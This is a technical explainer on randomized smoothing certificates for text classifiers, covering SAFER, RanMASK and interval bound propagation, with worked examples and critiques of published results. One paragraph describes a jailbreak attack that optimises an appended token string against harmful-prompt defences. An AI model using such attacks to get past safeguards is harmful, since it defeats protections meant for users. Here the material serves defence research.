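# Randomized smoothing for text classifiers and jailbreak defences

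## What a smoothed classifier is and what its certificate states

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool and proves, one input at a time, how much tampering it takes to change the answer. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, the defender can use a short probability argument to prove that no attacker limited to a stated kind of change can alter the result. Researchers developed the method for images in 2018 and 2019. From 2020 they adapted it to text, first for models that sort reviews and later for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

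Smoothing addresses the tendency of text classifiers to change their label after a small edit to the text. Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative, labels "one of the best films made this year" positive, but labels it negative when someone replaces "best" with "better". A reader would still take the sentence as praise. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives this swap, along with "films" to "movies", as typical of the changes that fool such models, and *HotFlip* (2017) lists texts that a neural classifier gets wrong after a change to a single character. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran an existing word-swapping attack against BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on film reviews from IMDB, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%.

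Ruling out such attacks by trying every combination of swaps would take too long even for a short text. A 20-word review in which each word has four acceptable substitutes has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, and a classifier that handles a thousand texts a second would need about 3,000 years to label them all. Attack programs search only a small, well-chosen part of these versions, which can turn up a damaging swap but can't prove that none exists.

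### The vote

Smoothing avoids the enumeration by changing the classifier. The ordinary model becomes the base classifier, f, whose only job is to label randomly altered copies. The rule by which the defender draws those copies is the noise distribution; it might replace words with related words, hide them or delete them. The noise rate, r, is the fraction of words, tokens or characters that the noise alters, or the chance that it alters each one. For an input x and a label c, the vote share p is the probability that f gives label c to a random copy z of x:

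p_c(x) = Pr[ f(z) = c ].

The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label with the largest vote share. It is a different model from f and can disagree with f even on texts that nobody has tampered with.

Any proof about g assumes a perturbation model, which is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as replacing at most d words. This attacker can reach every text within Hamming distance d of the original, where Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. A certificate is a proof that g returns the same label for every input in the perturbation model, with a stated chance of error from sampling. The certified radius is the largest d for which the proof holds for a given input. Researchers score a whole test set by certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that g labels correctly and that also have a certificate against the stated changes.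 If g labels 90 reviews out of 100 correctly, and 70 of those have a certified radius of three words or more, certified accuracy at three words is 70%.

### The lost-overlap argument

The simplest text certificates rely on the overlap between the random copies of the original text x and those of the altered text x′. If the noise is heavy and the attacker's change is small, the two sets of copies are largely the same. The base classifier labels a given copy the same way whichever text it came from, so the two votes can differ only because of copies that one text produces more often than the other.

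Write P(z | x) for the probability that the defender draws copy z from x. The probability mass that the two sets of copies have in common is the sum, over all z, of the smaller of P(z | x) and P(z | x′). The lost overlap is what remains:

δ = 1 − Σ min{ P(z | x), P(z | x′) }.

For any label c, the difference between the two vote shares, p_c(x) − p_c(x′), is the sum of P(z | x) − P(z | x′) over the copies z that f labels c. Dropping the negative terms cannot lower this sum, and neither can adding the positive terms from copies with other labels. After both steps, the sum runs over every copy that x produces more often than x′ does, so it equals δ. Exchanging x and x′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so no vote share can change by more than δ. If p_c(x) > 1/2 + δ, label c still has more than half the vote at x′, and g returns it there too.

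A toy case with four possible copies illustrates the bound. The noise can change only the adjective in "a great film". The defender keeps the adjective with probability 0.4 and replaces it with each of three others with probability 0.2. The attacker changes "great" to "good".

| Copy | Probability from "a great film" | Probability from "a good film" | Shared | Label from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
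| a great film | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | positive |
| a good film | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | negative |
| a fine film | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | positive |
| a superb film | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | positive |

The base classifier labels the original positive and the altered text negative. The shared mass is 0.8, so δ is 0.2. The vote share for "positive" at the original is 0.8, which exceeds 0.7, so the certificate holds. Adding up the third column for the copies labelled positive gives a vote share of 0.6 at the altered text, a drop of 0.2, which is the most the bound allows. Because the noise treats the four adjectives alike, a swap to "fine" or "superb" also has δ = 0.2, and one calculation covers all three attacks. Real systems also avoid checking each altered text, by choosing noise for which a formula gives the largest possible δ, based on either the overlap between lists of related words or the number of hidden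 words.

A missing certificate does not show whether an attack exists, because the test can fail even when there is none. Suppose f instead labels "a great film" negative and the other three copies positive. The vote share for positive at the original is then 0.6, below the 0.7 needed for a certificate, but each of the three swaps raises it to 0.8, so none of them changes the smoothed classifier's label.

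The bound is also loose when f labels all four copies positive. The altered text must then get a vote share of 1 too, but the bound guarantees only 0.8. This gap arises because both texts can produce every copy, but at different rates. Many kinds of text noise avoid it because each copy is either equally likely from both texts or impossible from one of them. Ye and colleagues prove that, for their random word substitutions, no tighter bound can be derived from the vote shares alone.

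With more than two labels, the test can instead compare the top two. The leading label's share can fall by at most δ and the runner-up's can rise by at most δ, so the leading label stays ahead if its lead is more than 2δ. For example, shares of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 pass at δ = 0.1, although no label has a majority.

None of these steps depends on how the base classifier f works, so the proof is the same whether f is a small network or a large commercial model that the defender can only query with text.

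### Estimating the vote

A real text has far too many possible copies for anyone to compute a vote share exactly. The defender draws N of them at random and counts, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation. The raw fraction is not safe to put into the proof, since a lucky draw can push it above the true share. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, whose procedure much later work follows, replace the fraction with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence limit for proportions. Given k votes out of N and an accepted chance of error α, the bound is the value p_low that solves

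Pr[ Binomial(N, p_low) ≥ k ] = α.

In words, it is the true share at which a count as high as the one observed would turn up only with probability α.

If 990 of 1,000 copies get the label "positive" and the defender wants 99% confidence (α = 0.01), the equation gives a p_low of about 0.98. If the true share were 0.98, a run of 1,000 copies would average 20 with a different label, and about one run in a hundred would have ten or fewer, which matches α. The certificate then covers every change whose lost overlap is below 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48. The bound also depends on the number of copies. When 99% of them get the label, p_low is only about 0.935 for 100 copies and about 0.987 for 10,000. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a p_low of only 0.995.

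The remaining 1% is the chance that the defender's random draw put p_low above the true share, in which case the certificate may be false. It is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. Trying a hundred allowed changes does not help an attacker, because all of them fail if the draw was sound. Across a large test set with α = 0.01 for each text, up to one text in a hundred can be expected to carry a certificate it should not have. Cohen and colleagues set α at 0.001 and also give a formula that corrects certified accuracy for these cases.

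Their procedure also uses a small first batch of copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess the winning label, and a fresh, much larger batch to bound that label's share. Using one batch for both would favour whichever label appeared unusually often in it by chance.

The certificate applies to g, the vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system uses only a sample of that vote. Cohen and colleagues have the system abstain when the sampled vote is too close to call. They point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the true vote so close to one half that the system often abstains, even though the certified label would still win.

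### From images to text

The first certificates of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a formal standard for adding randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record can shift the distribution of results only slightly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Adding suitable noise inside a classifier limits how far a small change to the pixels can move its average scores, so a label with a large enough lead is guaranteed to keep it. The approach was the first to give certificates for a network as large as Google's Inception on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs.

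Cohen and colleagues dropped the detour through privacy and obtained a sharper result. They add Gaussian noise, an independent bell-curve error of standard deviation σ, to every pixel. If the winning label has a vote share of at least p, above one half, no change of Euclidean length less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A vote share of 0.98 certifies a radius of about 2.05σ. The lost-overlap argument applied to the same noise would stop at about 1.29σ. The difference comes from the kind of slack that appeared in the toy case: Gaussian copies of two images cover the same ground at different densities, and Cohen and colleagues work out the worst base classifier consistent with the observed vote instead of assuming that the whole lost overlap counts against the label. They also prove that no larger radius is possible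 without further knowledge of f. On ImageNet one of their models reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, against 67% ordinary accuracy for the same model. The certificates took 100,000 noisy copies, or 110 seconds, per image.

Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart for words. Adding a small number to a pixel gives a slightly different shade, but there is no way to add 0.3 to the word "great". A defender could add noise to the vectors a model uses to represent words, but the attacker edits the text, and swapping one word can move the vector at that position a long way. Euclidean length is therefore a poor measure of such an attack, and the number of changed words is a better one.

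Some researchers working on images had already studied attackers of this type, who can change a few pixels by any amount. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantees to discrete inputs, using noise that gives some of the pixels random new values. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) instead keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels in each copy and marks the rest as missing. Two images then give the same copy whenever every altered pixel is among the missing ones, so the lost overlap is the chance that at least one altered pixel remains visible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi kept 45 pixels. For eight altered pixels, that chance is about 0.38, and a label needs a vote share above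 0.88 to be safe.

Levine and Feizi's method certified half of the MNIST test images against changes to eight pixels or more, compared with four for the random-value noise of Lee and colleagues. Levine and Feizi attribute the advantage to marking which pixels are missing, which lets the base classifier ignore them. With random values, the classifier cannot distinguish replaced pixels from real ones.

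Hiding needs almost no change to work on words. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies it to models that rank search results, gives the intuition. If the defender masks enough of a text and the attacker has altered only a few words, a random copy is unlikely to show all of the altered words, and those still visible are usually too weak to deceive the model. The lost-overlap proof is stricter, because it counts as lost every copy in which even one altered word is visible.

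### Proofs, attack results and correct labels

Most published defences come without certificates. Their designers run known attacks and report how often the attacks fail. This is useful evidence, but it gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a change that the attacks missed may still work. Cohen and colleagues recall that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had done well on such tests. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and Lecuyer and colleagues stress that it holds against any future attack that stays within the perturbation model.

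The two kinds of number can differ widely for the same system. Levine and Feizi's MNIST model has a median certified radius of eight pixels, while the attack they ran against it needed a median of 31 to succeed. The true figure lies between the two. In Ye and colleagues' results on film reviews, the 20.1% for ordinary BERT is an upper bound, which a better attack might lower. Their smoothed BERT has a certified accuracy of 87.35%, and no swaps from their synonym table can bring it below that, apart from sampling error. The certificate doesn't cover swaps from outside the table.

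Measured robustness is especially unreliable for randomised defences, because randomness hampers the attacker's search whether or not the defended model is robust. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a strong attack that optimises a string of tokens at the end of a harmful prompt. Most of the deterministic defences they tested fell to 0% robustness, while randomised defences stayed above 60% against a 20-token string. The researchers regard this remaining robustness as an illusion, because 20 tokens are enough to change a prompt's meaning. Their certificate for one randomised detector of harmful prompts covers about two changed tokens on average.

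Neither a certificate nor a failed attack shows that the label is right. A classifier that labels every review positive has an unlimited certified radius but is wrong about every negative review. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs the classifier labels correctly, and Cohen and colleagues distinguish between matching the true label and matching what the smoothed classifier would return with unlimited samples. In one of their ImageNet tests, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, the system abstained on 1% of images and otherwise almost always returned the smoothed classifier's answer, but that answer was wrong for 30% of the images.

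## SAFER: certificates against synonym substitution

Ye and colleagues built SAFER to defend against an attacker who swaps words for synonyms. A fixed table lists the allowed swaps, and the attacker may replace any number of words in the text, even all of them. The defender has the same table and uses it to design the noise.

### The attacker's table and the defender's noise

The table starts from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "good" and "bad" end up close together despite expressing opposite sentiments. Ye and colleagues therefore first adjust the vectors, mainly with counter-fitting, which moves known synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Two words then count as synonyms if the cosine of the angle between their vectors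 is at least 0.8. The synonym set S_x of a word x contains x and all its synonyms.

The defender draws replacements from a different and often longer list, the perturbation set P_x, and builds it by following chains of synonyms. If the table links "film" to "movie" and "movie" to "picture", then "film" and "picture" belong to the same group, even if that pair fails the 0.8 test. P_x is the whole group if the group has at most K words, and otherwise the K members most similar to x. The default is K = 100.

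The defender makes each random copy by independently replacing every word with one drawn uniformly from its perturbation set. The set includes the original word, so a word with 100 options stays unchanged in one copy out of 100 on average. A word with no synonyms always stays unchanged, and the attacker can't change it either.

### From overlapping lists to a certificate

When the attacker replaces x with x′, a random copy can come from both texts only if the word drawn at that position belongs to both P_x and P_x′. The worst case for the defender is the synonym whose list has the least in common with that of x:

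q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|.

The draws at different positions are independent, so these shares multiply. Theorem 1 of SAFER gives the lost overlap for an attacker who can replace at most d words:

δ = 1 − q₍₁₎ × q₍₂₎ × … × q₍d₎,

where q₍₁₎ to q₍d₎ are the d smallest values of q_x in the text. The defender can compute all the q_x in advance from the table, so finding the most damaging attack takes only a sort. The certificate then uses the test for the top two labels: the leading label is safe if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2δ.

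Suppose a text has three words with overlaps of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the attacker may change all of them. The shared probability is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so δ is 0.28 and the lead must exceed 0.56. In a two-label task, the winner needs more than 78% of the vote. If the attacker could change only one word, δ would be 0.2 and the threshold would be 70%. The threshold is the same for two changes as for three, because the remaining word has an overlap of 1.

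Sampling raises the threshold a little. Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 copies per text and accept a 1% chance of error. They bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true value. With two labels, this adds 0.046 to the required lead, so the winner in the three-word example needs about 80.3% of the sampled votes.

The product shrinks fast as texts get longer. With ten words at an overlap of 0.9 each, only 35% of the probability is shared, and the lost overlap of 0.65 is too large for even a unanimous vote to be certified. If the overlaps are 0.99, the attacker needs 69 such words to rule out a certificate. IMDB film reviews can run to hundreds of words, and a review that long can be certified against changes to all its words only if nearly every overlap is 1 or extremely close to it.

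### Words the smoothed classifier cannot tell apart

The way SAFER builds its lists produces overlaps of exactly 1 for many words. Two synonyms always belong to the same group, because a single synonym link is enough to connect them. If the group has at most K members, each member's perturbation set is the whole group. Swapping one member for another then doesn't change the noise distribution or any vote share, so the smoothed classifier gives the same output for both words, whatever the base classifier does with them.

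This is why SAFER can certify a review even when the attacker may change every word. If every word in the review either belongs to a small group or has no synonyms, δ is zero, and the leading label only has to lead by enough to cover the sampling error. The certificate also covers some substitutions outside the synonym table. As long as a word's group is small, replacing the word with a synonym of a synonym, or with one any number of steps further along the chain, doesn't change the smoothed classifier's output.

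The drawback is that meaning can drift a long way along a chain. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two links can add up to 74 degrees, a cosine of 0.28, and three can exceed a right angle, which makes the cosine negative. These are the largest angles possible, and typical chains may stay closer. But *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports that chains connected words with opposite meanings in another table, which had up to eight neighbours per word. Merging all linked words in a vocabulary of 50,000 put 19,122 of them in one group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, which leaves about 6,500 in smaller groups.

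The cap K limits the damage in a group of that size. With K = 100, the defender replaces "good" only with one of its 100 nearest words, so most of the 19,122 can never replace it. But the lists of two synonyms no longer coincide, and their overlap can fall below 1. With a convolutional network (a fairly shallow model that scans short runs of words) as base classifier, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 65.58% at K = 20, 81.16% at K = 100 and 65.13% at K = 1,000. It is lower at K = 20 because the lists share too few words, and at K = 1,000 because the lists are so long that the copies lose much of the review's meaning, which also reduces accuracy on untouched reviews to 67.54%.

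Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) criticise SAFER on these grounds in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. They write that its noise forces "semantically unrelated words" together and so weakens the classifier. They were promoting a competing method, and they tested SAFER on the table with the 19,122-word group, where drift is probably worse than on SAFER's own table. But the mechanism they describe is real, since SAFER gets its strongest guarantees by discarding distinctions between words.

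### Why the vote alone cannot give more

Ye and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone support no stronger certificate by building a worst-case base classifier. In the three-word example, a random copy of the original text has a 28% chance of being one that the altered text can't produce. The worst-case classifier labels all of these copies positive, and it labels every copy that only the altered text can produce negative. The copies that both texts can produce hold the other 72% of the probability, of which it labels 50 points positive and 22 points negative. "Positive" then gets 78% of the vote at the original text and 50% at the altered text, which is a tie.

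A defender who sees only the 78% can't distinguish this classifier from a well-behaved one, so the certificate has to stop at exactly 78%. Ye and colleagues give a similar construction for every combination of vote shares and lost overlap. A real network's mistakes are unlikely to line up so neatly with the boundary between two word lists, but a defender would have to look inside the model to rule that out.

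The other way to certify more texts is to widen the margin of the vote. Ye and colleagues train the base classifier on noised text, drawing fresh random copies of the reviews for each round of training. A model trained only on ordinary reviews would vote inconsistently across noised copies, in which most of the words may have changed. For BERT, they keep the pretrained network fixed and train only the top layer on noised text. The proof doesn't depend on this training, which affects only how many texts can be certified.

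Ye and colleagues call the method "structure-free" because the defender needs only the base classifier's labels. This is the main practical difference from earlier certified defences.

### Interval bound propagation, the rival method

Two earlier papers use interval bound propagation to certify robustness to word substitutions: *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). This method encloses the vectors of all allowed inputs in a simple region, then computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other label's score, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the prediction.

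Ye and colleagues ran both systems with SAFER's synonym table and no limit on the number of swaps. The table below gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Base model | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* | Word-level convolutional network | 79.74 | 14.00 |
| Huang and colleagues | Word-level convolutional network | 78.74 | 12.36 |
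| Ye and colleagues | Word-level convolutional network | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| Ye and colleagues | Character-level convolutional network | 82.03 | not reported |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT | 87.35 | not reported |

With the same kind of network, SAFER's lead on IMDB is 1.42 points, or about 18 reviews in a test sample of 1,250. I would not read much into a gap that small, because another sample or another choice of K could erase it. At K = 50, SAFER certified 77.32%, less than either rival. On Amazon product reviews, the lead is almost 11 points over a sample of 6,500, which is far too large to be chance, but SAFER still leaves three quarters of the reviews without a certified correct label. Amazon has five labels to IMDB's two, which makes the task harder and may also leave smaller margins between neighbouring labels.

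The case for smoothing is stronger on BERT. Interval bound propagation has no usable result to compare with smoothing's 87.35%, because its ranges widen at each layer. Huang and colleagues studied only shallow networks and warned that their bounds would probably loosen with depth. When Zhao and colleagues tried the method on BERT, the ranges became too wide to use, and they reported the result as "N.A."

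Unlike SAFER, interval bounds apply to the network itself instead of a vote, and they have no sampling error. Huang and colleagues' method also needs only two passes through the network per text, compared with 5,000 for SAFER. But the network needs special training to keep the ranges narrow. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, certified accuracy on IMDB was 0.1% for a convolutional network with ordinary training and 74.2% for one trained to narrow its ranges.

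Ye and colleagues also write that these methods can't handle character-level models, which is too broad. Huang and colleagues trained such a model with interval bounds, and an exhaustive check showed that it labelled 73.1% of short film-review passages correctly under every combination of up to three keyboard typos. Synonyms are presumably harder for a character-level model, because a synonym rarely has the same number of letters as the word it replaces.

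The ranking also depends on the synonym table, so a certified accuracy for synonym attacks means little unless the table is reported with it. Zhao and colleagues reran the comparison with the table from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's. SAFER with BERT now certified 69.20% on IMDB, against 68.60% for interval bounds on a shallow network. On Yelp, a set of business reviews, it certified 80.63%, against 83.81% for interval bounds. Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter error level of 0.1%, and their training may have differed, so the table may not explain the whole fall from 87.35% to 69.20% on IMDB.

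### What the known table takes for granted

If the attacker ignores the synonym table and substitutes a word from a different group, the new word's perturbation set shares no words with the original word's, so the overlap is zero and δ is 1. One such swap voids the certificate, even if the vote was unanimous and the rest of the text is unchanged.

Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the defender's synonym table, and published attack programs use different ones. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tests its defence with an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary of word relations. Huang and colleagues use PPDB, a database of paraphrases. Each source allows some swaps that a cosine threshold on GloVe vectors would exclude.

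Ye and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their conclusion, where they leave the "out-of-list attack" to future work. They suggest a fix they call naive, which is to add the out-of-vocabulary token, the placeholder for any word the model doesn't know, to every word's synonym set. This would cover misspellings and invented words, but not swaps to known words that the table omits. It also causes a problem for SAFER's chains, because a placeholder that is a synonym of every word would link the whole vocabulary into one group. The placeholder's list of 100 words could have little in common with most other lists, so nearly all the overlaps would become very small.

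The theorem also requires a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size. Suppose x has a set of 10 words and its synonym x′ has a set of 100 that includes those 10. The formula gives an overlap of 1, which would wrongly imply that the swap is harmless. If the base classifier labels the 10 shared words positive and the other 90 negative, "positive" would get the whole vote at x but only a tenth of it at x′. SAFER avoids this problem because synonyms share a group, and all sets drawn from one group are the same size.

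That argument holds only if the synonym relation is symmetric, meaning that x′ is in the table for x whenever x is in the table for x′. A cosine threshold guarantees symmetry, but lists of nearest neighbours don't, since a rare word may have a common word among its eight nearest while the common word has eight closer neighbours. A defender using such lists would first have to add the missing reverse entries.

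The assumption I find hardest to defend is that every entry in the table preserves the correct label. Whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence, which a table of word pairs ignores. One of Huang and colleagues' test reviews describes a film that "fails loudly in execution". Their database lists "aloud" as a synonym for "loudly", and that swap changed a classifier's label from negative to positive. A reader would find the new phrase odd but still negative, so the classifier was at fault. Other swaps can change the correct label. For example, a table might link "cheap" with "inexpensive", but "the effects look cheap" is an insult, while "the effects look inexpensive" is hardly a criticism. A certificate that covers such a swap guarantees that the classifier gives both texts the same label, so if they deserve different labels, one prediction is wrong. Certified accuracy doesn't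 measure this error, because researchers compare the prediction only with the original text's label.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reduces the risk by using a language model to remove swaps that make the sentence much less plausible. It also checks every swap against the original text, so the attacker can't replace a synonym with one of its own synonyms. Its synonym table is based on an earlier attack, and human judges found that the texts altered by that attack kept their labels. This is some evidence that swaps from filtered tables preserve labels, but SAFER has no such filter and lets the attacker change every word at once.

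### Later work on the table

Several successors to SAFER kept the known synonym table but changed the noise. WordDP, by Wang and colleagues, assumes that the table is symmetric and that all synonyms of a word share one synonym set, a condition SAFER's chains produce when groups are small. WordDP samples rewritten texts and gives more weight to those whose base-classifier scores are close to the input's. Its certificate comes from differential privacy and covers changes to a stated maximum number of words. The winning label's score must be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, where a smaller ε means a flatter weighting. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 2.7, so in a two-label task the winning label must have a little over 73% of the total score, before any allowance for sampling error.

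Zhao and colleagues also keep the table but don't use perturbation sets. A small encoder turns the text into a vector, and interval bounds limit how far any allowed combination of swaps can move that vector. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the vector and takes a vote, as Cohen and colleagues do for images, and the certificate holds if the certified radius is at least as long as the largest possible move. The interval bounds need to cover only the shallow encoder, so the classifier after it can be as deep as BERT. On the table where SAFER certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews and 80.63% of Yelp reviews, this system certified 76.45% and 90.58%.

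*Text-CRS* (2023) criticises SAFER's uniform sampling as unrealistic because some synonyms are much closer in meaning than others. Its own noise favours the closer ones. SAFER's proof remains valid, since it covers any listed synonym the attacker picks, but uniform sampling can affect accuracy because the base classifier receives distant synonyms as often as close ones.

RanMASK (2021) drops the known table altogether by hiding words instead of replacing them, as *RobustMask* later did.

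## RanMASK: certificates from randomly masked words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced RanMASK in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) published a longer journal version under the same title. The defender makes random copies of a text, replacing most of the words in each copy with a mask token. Developers already train BERT and similar models to predict words hidden by this token.

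The attacker may change any d words to anything, including synonyms, unrelated words and misspellings such as "fo0tba1l". A misspelled word counts as one change no matter how many of its characters differ. Zeng and colleagues point out that some published attacks use BERT to generate substitutes during the attack, so no table could list them in advance.

### The theorem

Let h be the number of words in the text and s the number that stay visible in each copy. The defender picks the s visible positions at random, with every set of s positions equally likely. At a masking rate of 90%, a 40-word text keeps four words. As in SAFER, the defender trains the base classifier on noised text, here masked at the same rate.

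As with Levine and Feizi's hidden pixels, the lost overlap is the chance that at least one altered position stays visible. For d altered words it is

Δ = 1 − C(h−d, s) / C(h, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Theorem 1 of RanMASK multiplies Δ by a second factor:

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ β Δ.

β is the fraction that f labels c among the masked copies of the original text that show at least one attacked position. An attack can remove only these votes for c, which make up βΔ of the total, so c keeps its majority if p_c(x) − βΔ > 1/2. Setting β to 1 gives the bound that Levine and Feizi use for pixels.

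Suppose the text has 40 words, the attacker changes five, and β is 1. With four words visible, the share of copies that hide all five changes is C(35, 4)/C(40, 4) = 52,360/91,390, or about 0.57. Δ is then about 0.43, so the winning label needs about 93% of the vote. With 20 words visible, only 2.4% of the copies hide all five changes. Δ is then about 0.98, and even a unanimous vote falls far short.

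For a single altered word, Δ is s/h, the fraction of words that stay visible. A unanimous vote passes the test only if s/h is below one half, so the defender must mask more than half the words to certify one change. In a long text, masking a fraction r of the words hides all d altered words with probability roughly r^d, which must also exceed one half. The largest possible radius is therefore one word at 60% masking, three at 80%, six at 90% and thirteen at 95%. Real votes are rarely unanimous, so the radius for most texts is smaller.

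These limits hardly depend on the length of the text. Zeng and colleagues certify five words in a news text of about 43 words, or 12%, and compare this with Levine and Feizi's eight pixels out of 784, or 1%. Most of the difference comes from the news texts being short, though Zeng and colleagues credit it to the tighter bound that β provides. At 90% masking, the limit is six words for a long review too, where six words may be only 2% or 3% of the text.

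### What β measures

Zeng and colleagues introduce β because the altered words that masking leaves visible are often too weak to fool the classifier. But they define β on masked copies of the original text, so the attacker's new words don't affect it, and it doesn't measure how weak those words are.

β depends on which positions the attacker chooses. If the attacker picks the words that best reveal the correct label, f will correctly classify most of the copies that show those words, and β will be close to 1. A proof that covers every attacker must use the largest β over all possible choices, and there are 658,008 ways to choose five positions in a 40-word text.

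Zeng and colleagues instead drew 200 random sets of positions per text, estimated β for each set from up to 10,000 masked copies, and averaged the estimates. On AG News (short news items sorted by topic) and SST2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative), the average was almost identical to the vote share, so they set β equal to the estimated vote share in all later experiments.

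The agreement between β and the vote share is a mathematical necessity. Every copy shows the same number of words, so a random set of d positions is equally likely to overlap with the visible words of any copy. Averaged over all such sets, β exactly equals the vote share for any classifier and any d, and any measured difference is sampling noise. The experiment does not measure how far β can rise above its average when an attacker chooses the positions.

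Approximating β by the vote share can produce a false certificate. Suppose each masked copy of a 20-word review leaves one word visible, so there are only 20 possible copies and no need for sampling. The base classifier labels 12 copies positive and eight negative, which gives "positive" 60% of the vote. The attacker may change three words, so Δ is 0.15. With β set to 0.6, the test gives 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.51, which is above 0.5, so the review gets a certificate. But the attacker can replace three of the 12 positive words with negative ones, which cuts the positive vote to nine out of 20 and changes the label. For those three positions β is actually 1, and using that value gives 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so the review correctly gets no certificate.

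Theorem 1 is therefore sound, but the certificates that Zeng and colleagues report are estimates. They suggest that the prediction would stay the same if words changed at typical positions, while an attacker looks for the worst ones. The stated 95% confidence covers sampling error in the vote but not the error in β. A defender who wants a proof can set β to 1, or bound it separately for every set of positions. Bounding each set is manageable for a single changed word, which needs only 40 values in a 40-word text, but the number of sets grows quickly as more words change.

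The table gives the vote share the winning label needs under each choice, for a 40-word text with four words visible and before allowing for sampling error.

| Words changed | Δ | Vote needed with β = 1 | Vote needed with β = vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
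| 6 | 0.49 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible | impossible |

The approximation lowers the threshold by up to eight or nine points, which could matter for many texts, but it can't raise the limit of six words. Under Zeng and colleagues' own approximation, a text certified against five changes has a β above 0.87, so their claim that β is "far less than 1" can't be true of the texts with the largest radii.

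This step seems to have drawn no published criticism, and later work has reused it. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) have a language model fill in the masked words before an ordinary classifier labels the text. The theorem still applies as long as the same masked copy always gets the same filling. They note that the guarantee depends on appropriate estimates of β, and then set β to the vote share too.

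### The certified results

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the base classifier. They drew 1,000 masked copies of each text to pick the label and another 5,000 to certify it. Over half of the AG News texts are safe against any five changed words, at masking rates of 90% and 95%. On SST2, over half are safe against any two, at rates of 70% and 80%, but masking at those rates lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten points.

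The gap between the datasets comes from how much of a text the classifier needs to see. A news item usually has several words that indicate its topic, and a few of them are likely to survive heavy masking. But the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word. If "love" is the only positive word and the defender masks 70% of the text, most copies contain no sign of the correct label. At 90% masking, Zeng and colleagues couldn't train a useful classifier on SST2.

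Some of the published radii are too large to be right, whatever the value of β. At 40% masking, an altered word stays visible in about 60% of the copies, so no vote can certify a single change. Yet Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one word on AG News at that rate. They also report a median of two words on SST2 at 70% masking, where only 46% of the copies of a 19-word sentence hide both changes. The likely cause is their printed algorithm, which increases d until the test fails and then returns that failing value instead of the last one that passed. If their software does the same, every reported radius is one too high, and the headline figures should be four words on AG News and one on SST2. Gietz and Kalita may have inherited the error, since they report a median radius of one word at 10% masking, where an altered word is visible in 90% of the copies.

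In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) independently retrained RanMASK with RoBERTa and certified the full test sets of five datasets. On AG News at 80% masking, they found a median radius of two words, while Zeng and colleagues report three. A radius of three is barely possible at that masking rate, because the predicted class would need more than 99% of the vote on a 40-word text.

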